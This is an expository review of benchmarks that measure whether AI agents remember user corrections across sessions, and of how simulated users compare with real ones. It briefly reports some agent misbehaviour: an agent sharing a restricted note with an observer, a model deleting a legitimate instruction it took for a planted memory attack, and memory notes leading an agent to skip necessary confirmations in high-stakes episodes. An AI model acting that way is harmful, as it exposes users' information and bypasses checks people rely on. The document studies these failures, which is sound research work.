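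Memory can also make an agent perform worse. When Xue and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.7 in a different program, Agent-Zero, its average score was 0.08 lower with memory on than with memory off. A tester who ran it only with memory on would have seen a mediocre score, but not that memory had lowered it.

Two programs, Hermes and nanobot, had the same average gap of 0.13, but Hermes scored 0.64 and nanobot 0.57 on a separate measure of the evidence in their logs. For this measure, Xue and colleagues check whether the agent saved the right information and later read it back. Xue and colleagues suggest that future work check whether a note caused an action by deleting or corrupting individual notes, as Zhao and colleagues did with stored lessons.

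PAST-Bench's run with memory off resembles a no-correction control, but the agent loses everything from the earlier episodes, not just the correction. If the agent does better with memory on, something in memory helped, but that could be a description of the project rather than the correction. To isolate the correction, a tester would remove only the notes that contain it. PAST-Bench also has no condition that repeats the lesson just before the test, so its results can't be converted into normalised retention scores.

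### A correct fact and an unchanged habit

A case from PAST-Bench illustrates why a correct answer about an updated fact doesn't show that an agent has changed its behaviour. In an earlier session, a release freeze was moved from 14 June to 16 June. A later request asks for a summary that includes "the current Phoenix freeze date". An agent that writes "16 June" has used the new value, but the request specified exactly what to look up.

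In the other case, a rule from an earlier session allows outside observers to appear in summaries of a meeting but not to receive the source note. The later request is to share the note "with the people who should receive it", with no mention of observers or a rule. Hermes, running on MiniMax-M2.7, opened the note and sent it to all four participants, including an observer called Maya Ross, without ever searching its memory. A modified version of Hermes that checks saved rules before sharing anything did not send her the note.

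The same agent could get the date right and still send Maya Ross the note. Sending a note to everyone who attended is an easy default, and the agent would see no sign of a mistake in the result, while a missing date leaves an obvious gap in the summary. Unmodified Hermes failed both cases, so its results don't show an agent passing the first and failing the second. A tester could look for that pattern with two saved copies of an agent, asking one about the rule and telling the other to share a note.

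### Scoring the memory an agent writes

Some benchmarks score the agent's notes directly, which shows whether the agent stored a correction in a useful form before any later task depends on it. Letta, a company that sells memory software for agents, does this in a private benchmark called Context-Bench V2. The benchmark gives an agent an existing memory, often a messy one, and has a simulated user talk to the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol then judges how the agent handled its memory.

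In one scenario, an office agent's memory already contains three dated corrections about ordering, and the user makes a new complaint. Claude Fable 5 replaced the corrections with a general rule. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, kept all three and added a fourth. A program that checked only whether the latest complaint was in memory would pass both models.

A general rule should help more with a new kind of order than four separate complaints would, since the agent doesn't have to work out what the complaints have in common. But the rule may also lose detail or apply too broadly. If the complaints were all about lunches without a vegetarian option, "always order vegetarian food" would go beyond what the user wanted. Testing the agent on orders inside and outside the corrections' scope would show whether the rule or the separate complaints work better.

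Letta separately scores whether agents follow what is already in their memory. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook a legitimate standing instruction for an attack planted in its memory and deleted it. An agent could lose a correction this way even after storing it properly and reading it at the right time. According to Letta, Anthropic's models lead at writing memory, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 lead at following it. Outsiders can't check these rankings because the benchmark is private. GPT-5.6 Sol is also both a judge and one of the top-ranked models.

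*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) also scores memory and action separately, with one score for an agent's memory of the user, one for its memory of procedures and one for its execution of tasks. Its test set covers 20 simulated users and 500 sessions. Mehri and colleagues use a score for written memory as a training signal. The agent writes notes after a session, and a judge rewards notes that cover all of the user's objections without inventing any. The same score would also work as a test of whether a correction reached memory.

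### What the benchmarks plant and probe

The table leaves out DC-Bench and TellOnce, which test corrections on new tasks and belong to the next section.

| Benchmark | What the history contains | Delay | Probe | Corrections of the agent's own behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Events in the lives of two speakers | Up to 32 sessions | Mainly questions about the conversations | No |
| LongMemEval | Facts about the user, some of which change | About 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens of chat | A question in a new session | No |
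| Memora | Preferences, activities and goals, with many changes | A week, a month or a quarter | A request to recall, reason or recommend | No, the user's circumstances or tastes change |
| MemoryArena | Purchases, plans and results from earlier subtasks | Up to 15 earlier sessions | The next linked subtask | No |
| MOMENTO | A customer's goals, preferences and past actions | Several sessions | A service task with tools | No, the user's goals and preferences change |
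| MultiSessionCollab | Three preferences, which the user states when the agent violates them | Up to 19 further sessions | A new problem to solve together | Yes |
| PAST-Bench | Facts, rules and procedures, some of which change | One or more new sessions | A task that doesn't repeat the lesson | Mostly no, though a few families revise a procedure or form a rule after an error |
| Context-Bench V2 | An existing memory, sometimes with old corrections | None, because the tester supplies the memory | A new complaint, or a task that a stored note should affect | Yes, in the office-ordering scenario |

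## Testing whether a correction carries over to new tasks

A developer who tells an agent to use pnpm while it adds a date picker expects it to use pnpm again when it adds a chart next week. Most multi-session benchmarks can't test this, because their simulated users rarely complain about the agent's own work. Two studies do test it. In Vahdat and Vaezipoor's DC-Bench, a user corrects an agent's work on one company and then asks about another. The other study, by Zhou and colleagues, is an experiment with simulated users. It is larger than their diagnostic, which found that coding agents often break rules in their context.

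### Learn, freeze and test

The design has three phases. First, the agent works on a set of learning tasks while a user corrects it, and a memory system saves notes. Next, the tester freezes the memory, so that the agent can read it but nothing can change it. Finally, the agent does different tasks in new sessions, and the user neither repeats the corrections nor makes new ones. For the no-correction control, the agent does these same tasks without memory.

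Without the freeze, notes from one test task could affect the next, much as repeated probes do within a session. DC-Bench guards against this by starting every scenario with an empty memory.

The test task has to differ from the corrected one because an agent can repeat a fix without having learned the rule behind it. If asked to install the same date picker again, the agent could copy the pnpm command from a stored transcript. The correction would also be easy for the memory system to retrieve, since the new request would closely resemble the old one. Requesting a chart instead means the agent can't just copy the old command, and it makes the correction harder to retrieve.

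The two tasks can also differ too much. If the chart belongs to another team's project, the user may not want pnpm there, and what the test counts as a failure may be good judgement. The tester should therefore change the subject of the task but keep whatever makes the correction apply.

### A correction about Acme, a question about Beta

DC-Bench has 71 scenarios in nine groups, with the agent working either as a financial analyst or in customer support. Behavioural change and recall test whether the agent applies a correction at all, and persistence tests whether it still does so when the correction is one of many messages. Conditional activation covers rules that hold only in certain cases, and temporal coherence covers rules that users later revise. Exception handling, generalisation boundary and scope precision test where a rule stops applying. Implicit learning tests whether the agent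 can learn from its own failed tool calls without being corrected.

One scenario, `content_qrr`, concerns which revenue figure to report. It works roughly as follows:

1. The agent answers a question about a company called Acme. It chooses its own tool calls, but the tools are mocked, meaning that they return data prepared for the scenario.
2. The user objects to the figure and asks for QRR (quarterly recurring revenue) instead.
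3. The memory system under test processes the transcript and saves what it considers useful.
4. In a new session, the user asks about a different company, Beta, without mentioning QRR. The agent sees only the request and whatever the memory system supplies.
5. GPT-4 scores the answer against a list of weighted requirements.

Each scenario has between three and eight such requirements, and a run's score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Programs also check fixed constraints, such as a ban on calling a certain tool, and breaking one sets the score to zero. Vahdat and Vaezipoor ran each scenario five times with each memory system and averaged the results. In `content_qrr`, the agent scored 0% without memory and 100% with any of the five memory systems the researchers built.

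They compared those five systems with four from other developers. Mem0 and Zep mainly store facts. AWM and Memp store procedures, which are descriptions of how to carry out a kind of task. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent, the results were:

| Memory | Compliance, all 71 scenarios | Scope precision, 8 scenarios | Average text supplied (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Mem0 | 12% | 45% | 25 |
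| Zep | 15% | 57% | 4 |
| AWM | 34% | 39% | 1,207 |
| Memp | 49% | 45% | 1,545 |
| Plain retrieval of transcript pieces | 55% | 65% | 1,705 |
| The same, with annotations | 63% | 70% | 1,063 |
| Linked records of past decisions | 70% | 81% | 1,651 |
| The same, plus lessons from tool errors | 82% | 78% | 1,641 |
| forge_dc, the final system | 95% | 96% | 159 |

The no-memory control isolates the effect of memory unusually well. Almost all of its 10% compliance comes from seven scenarios that the agent passed every time. Judging by names such as `no_persist` and `neg_transfer`, the agent should not apply a correction in these scenarios. In the other 64, the agent almost never behaved as wanted without memory, so memory accounts for nearly all the compliance there.

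The low scores of Mem0 and Zep are weak evidence of how well agents follow stored corrections. Zep supplied four tokens on average, too few for most rules, so it must often have supplied nothing. Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that both systems might do better with other settings. Even cutting old transcripts into pieces and pasting in the most relevant ones produced 55% compliance, more than any of the four outside systems. The ten implicit-learning scenarios contain no user corrections, but they also lower some of the scores. Without them, AWM would score about 40% and Memp about 55%, while forge_dc would stay at about 96%.

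forge_dc rewrites corrections before the agent needs them. A language model groups complaints about the same behaviour and turns each group into a short command. It also records who made the correction and at what point in the task the command would have prevented the mistake. The agent receives formatting rules, and any others that match the request, before it starts. The remaining rules appear between tool calls, when the agent reaches a similar point. Vahdat and Vaezipoor also tried adding a one-sentence reason to each rule. Compliance stayed the same or fell slightly on every model they tested, which they attribute to models weighing the reason and sometimes overriding the rule.

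Another test kept the original conversation in the agent's context, so storage and retrieval could not cause a failure. It used the 54 scenarios that don't depend on starting a new session. Compliance was 69%, or 90% when the agent also had forge_dc's rules. The 69% understates how well the agent applied corrections it could see, because the ten implicit-learning scenarios scored 0%. If all ten were among the 54, the others averaged about 85%. The agent could therefore carry most corrections from Acme to Beta when it could see the original exchange, and much of the outside systems' shortfall probably came from what they saved or supplied.

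The 95% score calls for more caution because Vahdat and Vaezipoor wrote the scenarios, corrections and scoring requirements, built the winning system, forge_dc, and adapted AWM and Memp for the comparison. If they refined forge_dc on the same 71 scenarios, part of its lead may come from fitting the benchmark closely. The judge, GPT-4, is also a very old model, though the programmatic checks limit the effect of any judging errors. forge_dc scored between 93% and 97% with five other models, including GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't depend on one agent. But those runs used the same scenarios, so they can't show how forge_dc would handle corrections that someone else wrote.

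DC-Bench also doesn't show which part of forge_dc matters most. Each of the five systems changes several things at once, and the last step, from 82% to 95%, combines shorter rules, better timing and a way to settle conflicts between users. The exception handling and generalisation boundary groups have only three scenarios each, so a single scenario moves a group's score by 33 points.

### ClawArena and the TellOnce experiment

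Zhou and colleagues used tasks that other researchers had designed. Some came from ClawArena (Ji, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which simulates the work of an office assistant whose sources disagree and change. In one scenario, an outage lasted four minutes according to a private message but 47 according to the monitoring data, and later documents change the evidence again. The agent answers multiple-choice questions about what happened and produces files that programs then check.

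ClawArena tests whether agents learn a user's preferences. The user first drops hints such as "put that in a table", then corrects the agent's output, then reveals preferences only through patterns of interaction, and finally gives no cues at all. Only the last stage counts towards the preference score. Ji and colleagues found that models that passed a loose check of a preference often failed a later check with added requirements. But learning and testing happen in the same scenario, and only 24 of the 337 questions in the current version involve a preference. A model's overall ClawArena score is therefore weak evidence of how well it retains corrections.

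Zhou and colleagues kept the questions and added three simulated users, each with a private list of preferences, conditions and exceptions. They used each scenario for either learning or testing, so no agent was tested on the later part of a scenario it had learned from. ClawArena supplied 8 learning scenarios with 240 questions and 16 test scenarios with 474. MemoryArena supplied 30 learning tasks with 211 questions and 60 test tasks with 415, all from its group travel tasks, which no method had completed in MemoryArena's own evaluation.

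During learning, the simulated user could correct the agent at most once per question. The corrections depended on what the agent did, so they differed between memory systems. Each memory system started empty for every combination of model, user and benchmark. During testing, the user made no corrections and did not answer the agent's questions.

The comparison included an agent without memory, Mem0, PGMem and Zoro. PGMem links memories in a graph and supplied one passage at a time, while Zoro supplies rules through planning tools. Zhou and colleagues' own system, TellOnce, turns each lasting correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions, and prepares a check for it where possible. It adds the relevant rules to the agent's context at every user turn, so the agent is reminded of a correction even though the user never repeats it. If a check finds a violation, TellOnce can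 block an action or send the answer back for revision up to three times.

The violation rate is the share of test questions in which the agent broke at least one preference that applied. Averaged over the three users, the rates were:

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | Zoro | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 99.3% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 100.0% | 39.2% |
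| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 99.0% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 55.4% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 57.8% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 14.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate of 39.2% is the share of questions on which it broke at least one preference, not the share of corrections it ignored. The rate therefore rises with the number of preferences that apply. For example, if five preferences applied to every question and an agent followed each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would still break at least one on 41% of questions (1 − 0.9⁵). This way of counting is especially strict on PGMem, because a single passage may not contain every preference that a question calls for.

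TellOnce's lead is large in every ClawArena setting but not in every MemoryArena setting. With GPT-5.6 Sol on the travel tasks, it beat PGMem by three points. That lead could easily be due to chance, because TellOnce's own results had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the three users.

Task scores barely reflected these differences. On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a preference every time without memory, yet it answered 77.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 78.5% with TellOnce. In all six settings, TellOnce's task score was within about 1.6 points of the best alternative. Other memory systems sometimes lowered task scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 53.7% on the travel tasks without memory, but 48.0% with PGMem and 39.8% with Zoro.

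To separate memory from enforcement, Zhou and colleagues also gave agents the learned rules as plain text and switched off the checks. GPT-5.6 Sol then had a violation rate of 55.5% on ClawArena. Better rules therefore accounted for 26 points of the 42.3-point gap between PGMem and TellOnce, and checking and revising accounted for the other 16.3. For Claude Haiku 4.5, better rules accounted for only 3.4 points and the checks for 15.9. The text-only figures measure retention better because a failed check acts as a reminder, as in the diagnostic, although the software still repeats the rules at every turn.

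One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the simulated users, wrote TellOnce's rules, ran many of its checks and scored the final answers. Luna scored the answers without knowing which memory system they came from, but the scores could still favour TellOnce. If Luna interprets a preference in an unusual way, TellOnce's checks will push agents towards that interpretation, and the scoring will then reward it. Mem0, PGMem and Zoro also used Luna to manage their memories, but they had no comparable step for reviewing the agent's answers. Having a different model or a person score a sample of answers would show how much this affects the results. The researchers also did not equalise computing time, so TellOnce may have used more than the other systems.

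In both studies, storing a correction in a general-purpose memory was often not enough, and short, explicit rules worked much better. Each team built the system that won its comparison, so it is less certain how much explicit rules help than that they help. Neither study tested how often agents comply when the correction is restated, so the best attainable compliance is unknown.

Zhou and colleagues also tested feedback about the quality of the work, using SWE-Together, a set of coding tasks in which a simulated user points out problems. After TellOnce had learned from 60 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's first attempts at 49 new ones scored an average of 38.6, compared with 37.0 without memory. By the end of each task, the average scores were 68.2 with TellOnce and 62.8 without memory. The small gain on first attempts is better evidence of what carried over, because the user had not yet commented on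 the new tasks.

### Corrections applied too widely

An agent that applied every correction to every task could do well on both studies' main measures. Zhou and colleagues count a violation only when a preference applies, so using pnpm in the wrong project would cost the agent nothing unless its task score fell as well. To detect over-application, a tester needs probes outside the correction's scope:

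| Limit on the correction | What the user said | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | "Use pnpm, except in the deployment scripts." | A deployment script that installs a library |
| Another user | One developer asked for pnpm and a colleague for npm. | A request from the colleague |
| Another project | "Use pnpm in this project." | A library for a project that uses npm |
| Withdrawn correction | "Use pnpm," and later, "We've gone back to npm." | Any new library |

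The right choice is npm in all four cases, but npm is also the agent's default, so an agent that had forgotten the correction would pass. Each of these probes must therefore be paired with one inside the correction's scope, and only an agent that passes both has retained the correction properly. The tester can measure over-application by how much memory lowers compliance on the out-of-scope probes.

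DC-Bench shows why overall compliance can't replace such probes. Compared with no memory, AWM raised compliance from 10% to 34% but lowered scope precision from 50% to 39%. Memp raised compliance to 49% but lowered scope precision to 45%. These drops are weak evidence on their own because, with only eight scope scenarios, each drop equals about one scenario or less.

The agent always passed the `neg_transfer` scenario without memory. It scored 40% with plain retrieval and 0% with each of the next three systems, even though those systems had much higher overall compliance. Their scope precision scores don't show this failure, because half of the eight scenarios require the agent to apply the right rule rather than hold back. The system with linked records raised scope precision from 50% to 81% while failing `neg_transfer` in every run. Of Vahdat and Vaezipoor's own five systems, only forge_dc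 passed all seven scenarios that the agent could pass without memory.

forge_dc handles conflicts between users by storing each rule with the name of the person who gave it. If one analyst wants QRR and another wants annual recurring revenue, the agent follows the rule of whoever is asking. If that person has expressed no preference, it follows the majority, and if there is no majority, it applies neither rule. Plain retrieval doesn't record who gave each rule, and it scored 0% in the `conflict` and `3user` scenarios.

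An agent can also over-apply a correction because its memory system saved a temporary instruction as permanent. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 192 instructions, which expressed 24 behaviours in eight ways each. Some were meant to last, some were temporary, like "for this refactor only, add no dependencies", and others didn't make clear when they applied. TellOnce saved 113 of the 120 lasting instructions and none of the 48 temporary or 24 unclear ones. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did the sorting instead, TellOnce kept only 18 of the 24 unclear ones out of memory.

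TellOnce has more difficulty when a new correction has to fit in with older rules. In 16 real cases of this kind, it made the right kind of change in 15, but also chose the right rule in only 13. It also makes more mistakes as rules accumulate. With 497 rules instead of 47, the share of selected rules that applied to the task fell from 84.8% to 70.2%, and the share of applicable rules that it found fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. A user who corrects an agent for years may therefore see it both over-apply corrections and forget them more often.

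Research on other kinds of memory suggests that the problem is widespread. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chat assistants on deliberately difficult cases and found that memories inappropriately influenced answers to unrelated requests in a median of 53% of cases across 18 models. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that personal memories can also distort the details of an agent's tool calls. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores. The resulting notes led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to act without necessary checks in 66–81% of simulated high-stakes episodes, compared with under 1% without memory.

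## How realistic simulated users are when they correct an agent

In both experiments on carrying corrections over to new tasks, scripts or language models played the user. Testers rely on simulated users because one comparison can take hundreds of runs, and no person could react the same way in all of them. Simulated users are also much cheaper. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) paid each participant £11 to read and judge three short replays of a coding session, whereas a message from their simulated user cost less than a cent.

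Resending a real user's recorded messages is even cheaper, but the user wrote each message in response to what the original agent did. If a new agent installs the date picker with pnpm, the recorded correction "Don't use npm here" no longer makes sense.

### Four kinds of simulated user

A fixed script sends prepared messages at set points, as Gamage's did when it kept telling agents to continue investigating. A scripted complaint may be about an error the agent didn't make, unless the script also supplies the error. *ReIn* (2026), which tests how agents recover from errors in conversation, supplies both the agent's mistake and the user's reply. Some of its users give "lazy feedback", such as "this is not what I want", without explaining what is wrong.

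A language model can instead play the user from a prompt that describes a goal, a personality or both. SWE-Interact, one of the simulators Kim and colleagues used for comparison, plays a busy colleague who reveals one requirement at a time. The model decides when the agent has fallen short and how to word the complaint.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a conditional script, which keeps a real user's recorded messages but attaches a condition to each. After each agent turn, a model reads a summary of what the agent just did and either sends a message or, by default, stays silent and lets the agent continue.

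Kim and colleagues replace the recorded messages with a model of the user's intents, meaning the outcomes or information the user wanted. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it and may have conditions for raising or dropping it. In one recorded session, the user asked for a hint in a command's help text only because a code review had suggested one. The simulated user asked for the hint in a replay where the review suggested it, but not in a replay where the review didn't.

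| Kind of simulated user | When it corrects | What it says | Whether it repeats a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | At a point chosen in advance | Prepared wording | Only if the script does |
| Goal or persona prompt | When the model thinks the work falls short | New wording each time | The model decides |
| Conditional script | When the agent's work meets a recorded condition | The content of the recorded message | Rarely, because sending a message uses it up |
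| Intent model | When the agent's work fails one of the user's criteria | New wording in the user's style | Yes, until the agent meets the criterion or makes no progress for four turns |

One advantage of the intent model for retention tests is that the simulated user can object again if later work undoes something the user asked for, because the criterion becomes unmet again. A conditional script built from a session with one complaint about npm can send that complaint only once, so it can't object if the error recurs.

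### Comparisons with people on customer service tasks

Two studies replaced the simulated user in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, with real people. Participants received a customer's instructions, such as which flight to change, and chatted with an agent that could look up and edit records.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people do 165 airline and retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-5.2. They then ran the same tasks with 31 models as the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. The researchers attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following the task instructions, not to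 greater realism.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving more information at once, and in a more orderly way, than people did. GPT-4o wrote three words or fewer in 1% of its messages, compared with 29% for people, and used polite phrases in 49%, compared with 15% for people. In one task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the human customer repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for not knowing which booking was right and asked the agent to add bags to another one.

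This example suggests that simulated customers let errors pass, but the study did not measure how often. It searched all of the customers' messages for signs of frustration, accusation or a change of approach without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake, so a customer who never complained may not have encountered one.

Simulated customers also rated the agent more highly after the conversation than people did. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's general performance by 18% of the scale and its resemblance to a human by 55%, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

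*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Success on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap as large as many differences between agents. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another test of agents that use tools, an agent running on GPT-5.5 scored 39.2 when GPT-4.1 played the user and 44.5 when GPT-5 did. A manual check of 312 simulated replies in that benchmark found only four that were wrong, so the choice of simulated user can change the result even when the individual replies are reasonable.

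Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. They divided the tasks into six levels by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%, and measured the average gap between success with simulated and real customers at each level:

| Participants | Success with people | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
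| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Success with simulated customers averages 50% across the six levels by design, and the rate for speakers of Standard American English is almost exactly the same. The averages match despite the gap of 11.7 points because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The simulated customers made the hardest tasks look harder than they were and some moderate ones look easier. Part of the error on the hardest tasks may be chance, since an agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time still has a 17% chance of failing all five of the runs used to set the task's level.

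The difference between the two American dialect groups was statistically significant after allowing for age, education and experience with AI, but the differences in success between countries were not. A simulated user in a retention test can therefore represent some people's corrections much better than others', although the study did not examine corrections separately.

Failures had different causes too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the real ones. Real customers misunderstood instructions or followed them only in part. A person correcting an agent can make similar mistakes, such as naming the wrong file, which a simulated user working from a tidy list of preferences is less likely to make.

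Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones do not necessarily push back less than real users. For *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had newer models write the user's next message in recorded chats where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 after 50% of challenges in a smaller sample.

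GPT-6 Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that a judging model considered false, Luna pushed back in 58% of cases, even though it was supposed to hold that belief itself. Real users pushed back in 12%. A simulated user that behaves like a fact-checker could miss corrections based on preference. For example, it could overlook an agent installing a library through npm, because nothing about that is factually wrong. It could also object to mistakes the real developer would never notice. Huang studied chat, not agents at work, so this is still a possibility to test.

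Better prompts have not solved these problems. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks, but its messages showed signs of emotion even less often than before, and its overall resemblance to people declined. When Huang showed GPT-6 Luna real users' replies to similar messages, its overall rate of pushback moved closer to theirs, but its pushback did not depend any more than before on whether the assistant had disagreed.

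### SWE-Together: replaying real coding sessions

Wu and colleagues started with 11,260 recorded coding sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and turned 109 of them, about 1%, into benchmark tasks. A program first selected sessions with several user messages, substantial code written by the agent and an identifiable public repository. A language model then rejected sessions whose main result depended on something outside the repository, such as a live service. Finally, another agent restored each repository to its starting state, wrote tests and prepared the instructions for the simulated user.

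The simulated user's instructions list what the original user wanted and what prompted each later message. A judging model scores the agent's work by checking the final repository against weighted goals that the researchers fixed before testing any agent. A run succeeds if it earns at least 85% of the available weight.

Wu and colleagues also count how much correcting each agent needed. A model labels every message from the simulated user, and the score for a run is

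User Correction = *N*correction + 0.2 × *N*nudge.

A user corrects the agent by saying that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track, and nudges it by only hinting at this, for example with a sceptical question. Two corrections and one nudge give a total of 2.2. New requests and approvals are not counted.

| Model | Successful runs | User Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
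| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Models that succeeded more often generally needed less correcting, with a correlation of −0.92 between the two columns. Because there are only seven models, the 95% confidence interval is wide (roughly −0.54 to −0.99), and the correlation depends mostly on the models at the top and bottom. GLM-5.1 needed slightly less correcting than GPT-5.5 despite succeeding less often.

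Like user effort in MultiSessionCollab, User Correction doesn't separate first complaints from repeated ones, so it is a weak measure of retention. We would also expect it to correlate with success even if no agent remembered anything, because weaker agents make more errors to correct.

To check the simulated user's realism, four people guessed which session in each of 156 pairs involved the real user. They chose the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgements (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they could not reliably tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues later gave a similar task to GPT-6 Luna, using their own replays of whole sessions. For SWE-Together's simulated user, its answers were 47.8 percentage points from the 50% expected by chance, so it could almost always tell the two apart. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the judges, agents and replays all differed.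 However, a session that seems human to a reader may still lack a complaint the real user would have made.

Another check compares the simulated user's messages with the real user's original requests. The simulated user conveyed 71–74% of what the real user had asked for, depending on the agent. The narrow range makes it fairer to compare agents, but the simulated user left out more than a quarter of the requests with every agent.

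Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user can't interrupt an agent in the middle of a turn, edit files itself or see the screen, and that the benchmark mostly covers tasks with clear goals. A developer watching the terminal might stop the first npm command, but the simulated user can object only after the turn ends, when the agent may have used npm several times.

### SWE-WhatIf: adapting to a different agent

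Kim and colleagues tested their intent model on 89 recorded sessions in which the real user had objected to at least one of the agent's actions. Of these, 65 came from SWE-Together and 24 from SWE-chat. They compared the model with SWE-Together's conditional scripts, SWE-Interact and a simulator with a plain goal prompt, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

To test replication, each simulator wrote the user's next reply at points in the original conversation, and GPT-6.1 Sol rated how closely each reply resembled the real one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the intent model scored 53.2 and SWE-Together 51.3. Almost all of the difference came from style, since the two were within a point of each other on content. When the simulators wrote three replies in a row, the scores were 44.9 and 40.4, and content also contributed to the difference. Even the higher scores are modest, because 50 corresponds to the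 middle of the judge's five-point scale.

To test robustness, the researchers paraphrased the sessions and merged some messages. On these altered sessions, the intent model and SWE-Together did about equally well, averaging 45.1 and 44.7.

The adaptation test comes closest to what a retention test needs. A model listed the actions each real user had objected to, and two versions of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 redid the task, one instructed to repeat those actions and the other to avoid them. For example, if a user had objected to an agent committing every change without asking, one version always committed everything and the other asked first. If a simulated user responds to what the agent does, the version that avoids those actions should look better.

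The score multiplied the share of goals met by a factor for the user's effort:

(*n*real + 1) / (*n*sim + 1)

Here *n*real and *n*sim are the numbers of messages the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. If the real user sent five and the simulated user sent two, the factor is 6/3, so the score doubles.

With the intent model, the agent that avoided the unwanted actions won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. It was ahead on 52 tasks and behind on 23 (*p* = 0.001). With the other three simulators, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which is compatible with chance. The researchers did not test whether 66.3% differs significantly from SWE-Together's 55.6%. Because the score rewards meeting goals as well as needing fewer messages, a win doesn't prove that the simulated user corrected the right actions.

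To see what had gone wrong, a model looked for four kinds of error in 178 replays per simulator:

| Error, at least once in a replay | Goal prompt | SWE-Interact | SWE-Together | Intent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for something too early | 77.5% | 53.4% | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| Asked for work the real user never wanted | 64.0% | 70.2% | 44.9% | 52.2% |
| Replied passively | 1.7% | 3.4% | 96.1% | 5.6% |
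| Left out a request that still applied | 18.5% | 23.6% | 35.4% | 21.3% |

SWE-Together's simulated user was passive at least once in 96.1% of replays. When the new agent did something the recorded one had not, no scripted message fitted, so the simulated user mostly accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. The 96.1% is not a rate of missed corrections, because it also includes replays where the simulated user kept the session going after the real user had stopped. A single passive reply is also enough for a long replay to count. The labels are approximate, because agreement between the labelling model and one of the researchers was moderate to good (κ = 0.65).

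The intent model has the opposite tendency. In a study with 16 people who read replays of their own sessions, 13 agreed that their simulated self reacted to the agent as they would, but three said it kept insisting on something they would have let go. One participant's simulated self kept asking for a live test after the agent had explained that it had no network access. The intent model also reads every command and its output, which few developers do, and ignores any kind of error that never came up in the recording.

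### What this does to retention scores

These studies measured how simulated users behave and how agents' overall success changes, but none ran the same retention test with both real and simulated users. The effects on retention scores therefore have to be inferred.

**Clear corrections.** A simulated user might write, "Please use pnpm instead of npm for every installation in this project." A real one might write, "no, not npm". The clearer message should raise compliance at every delay, but it need not raise the normalised retention score, *R*. *R* is the benefit of the delayed correction divided by the benefit of the restated one, so it stays the same if vague wording halves both. It rises only if clear wording also makes a correction last longer. ConPact provides some evidence of this for standing instructions, as one compactor kept more of them when they stated how long they applied.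 Nobody has measured how much clearer simulated corrections are than real ones in coding work, so how much they inflate scores is unknown.

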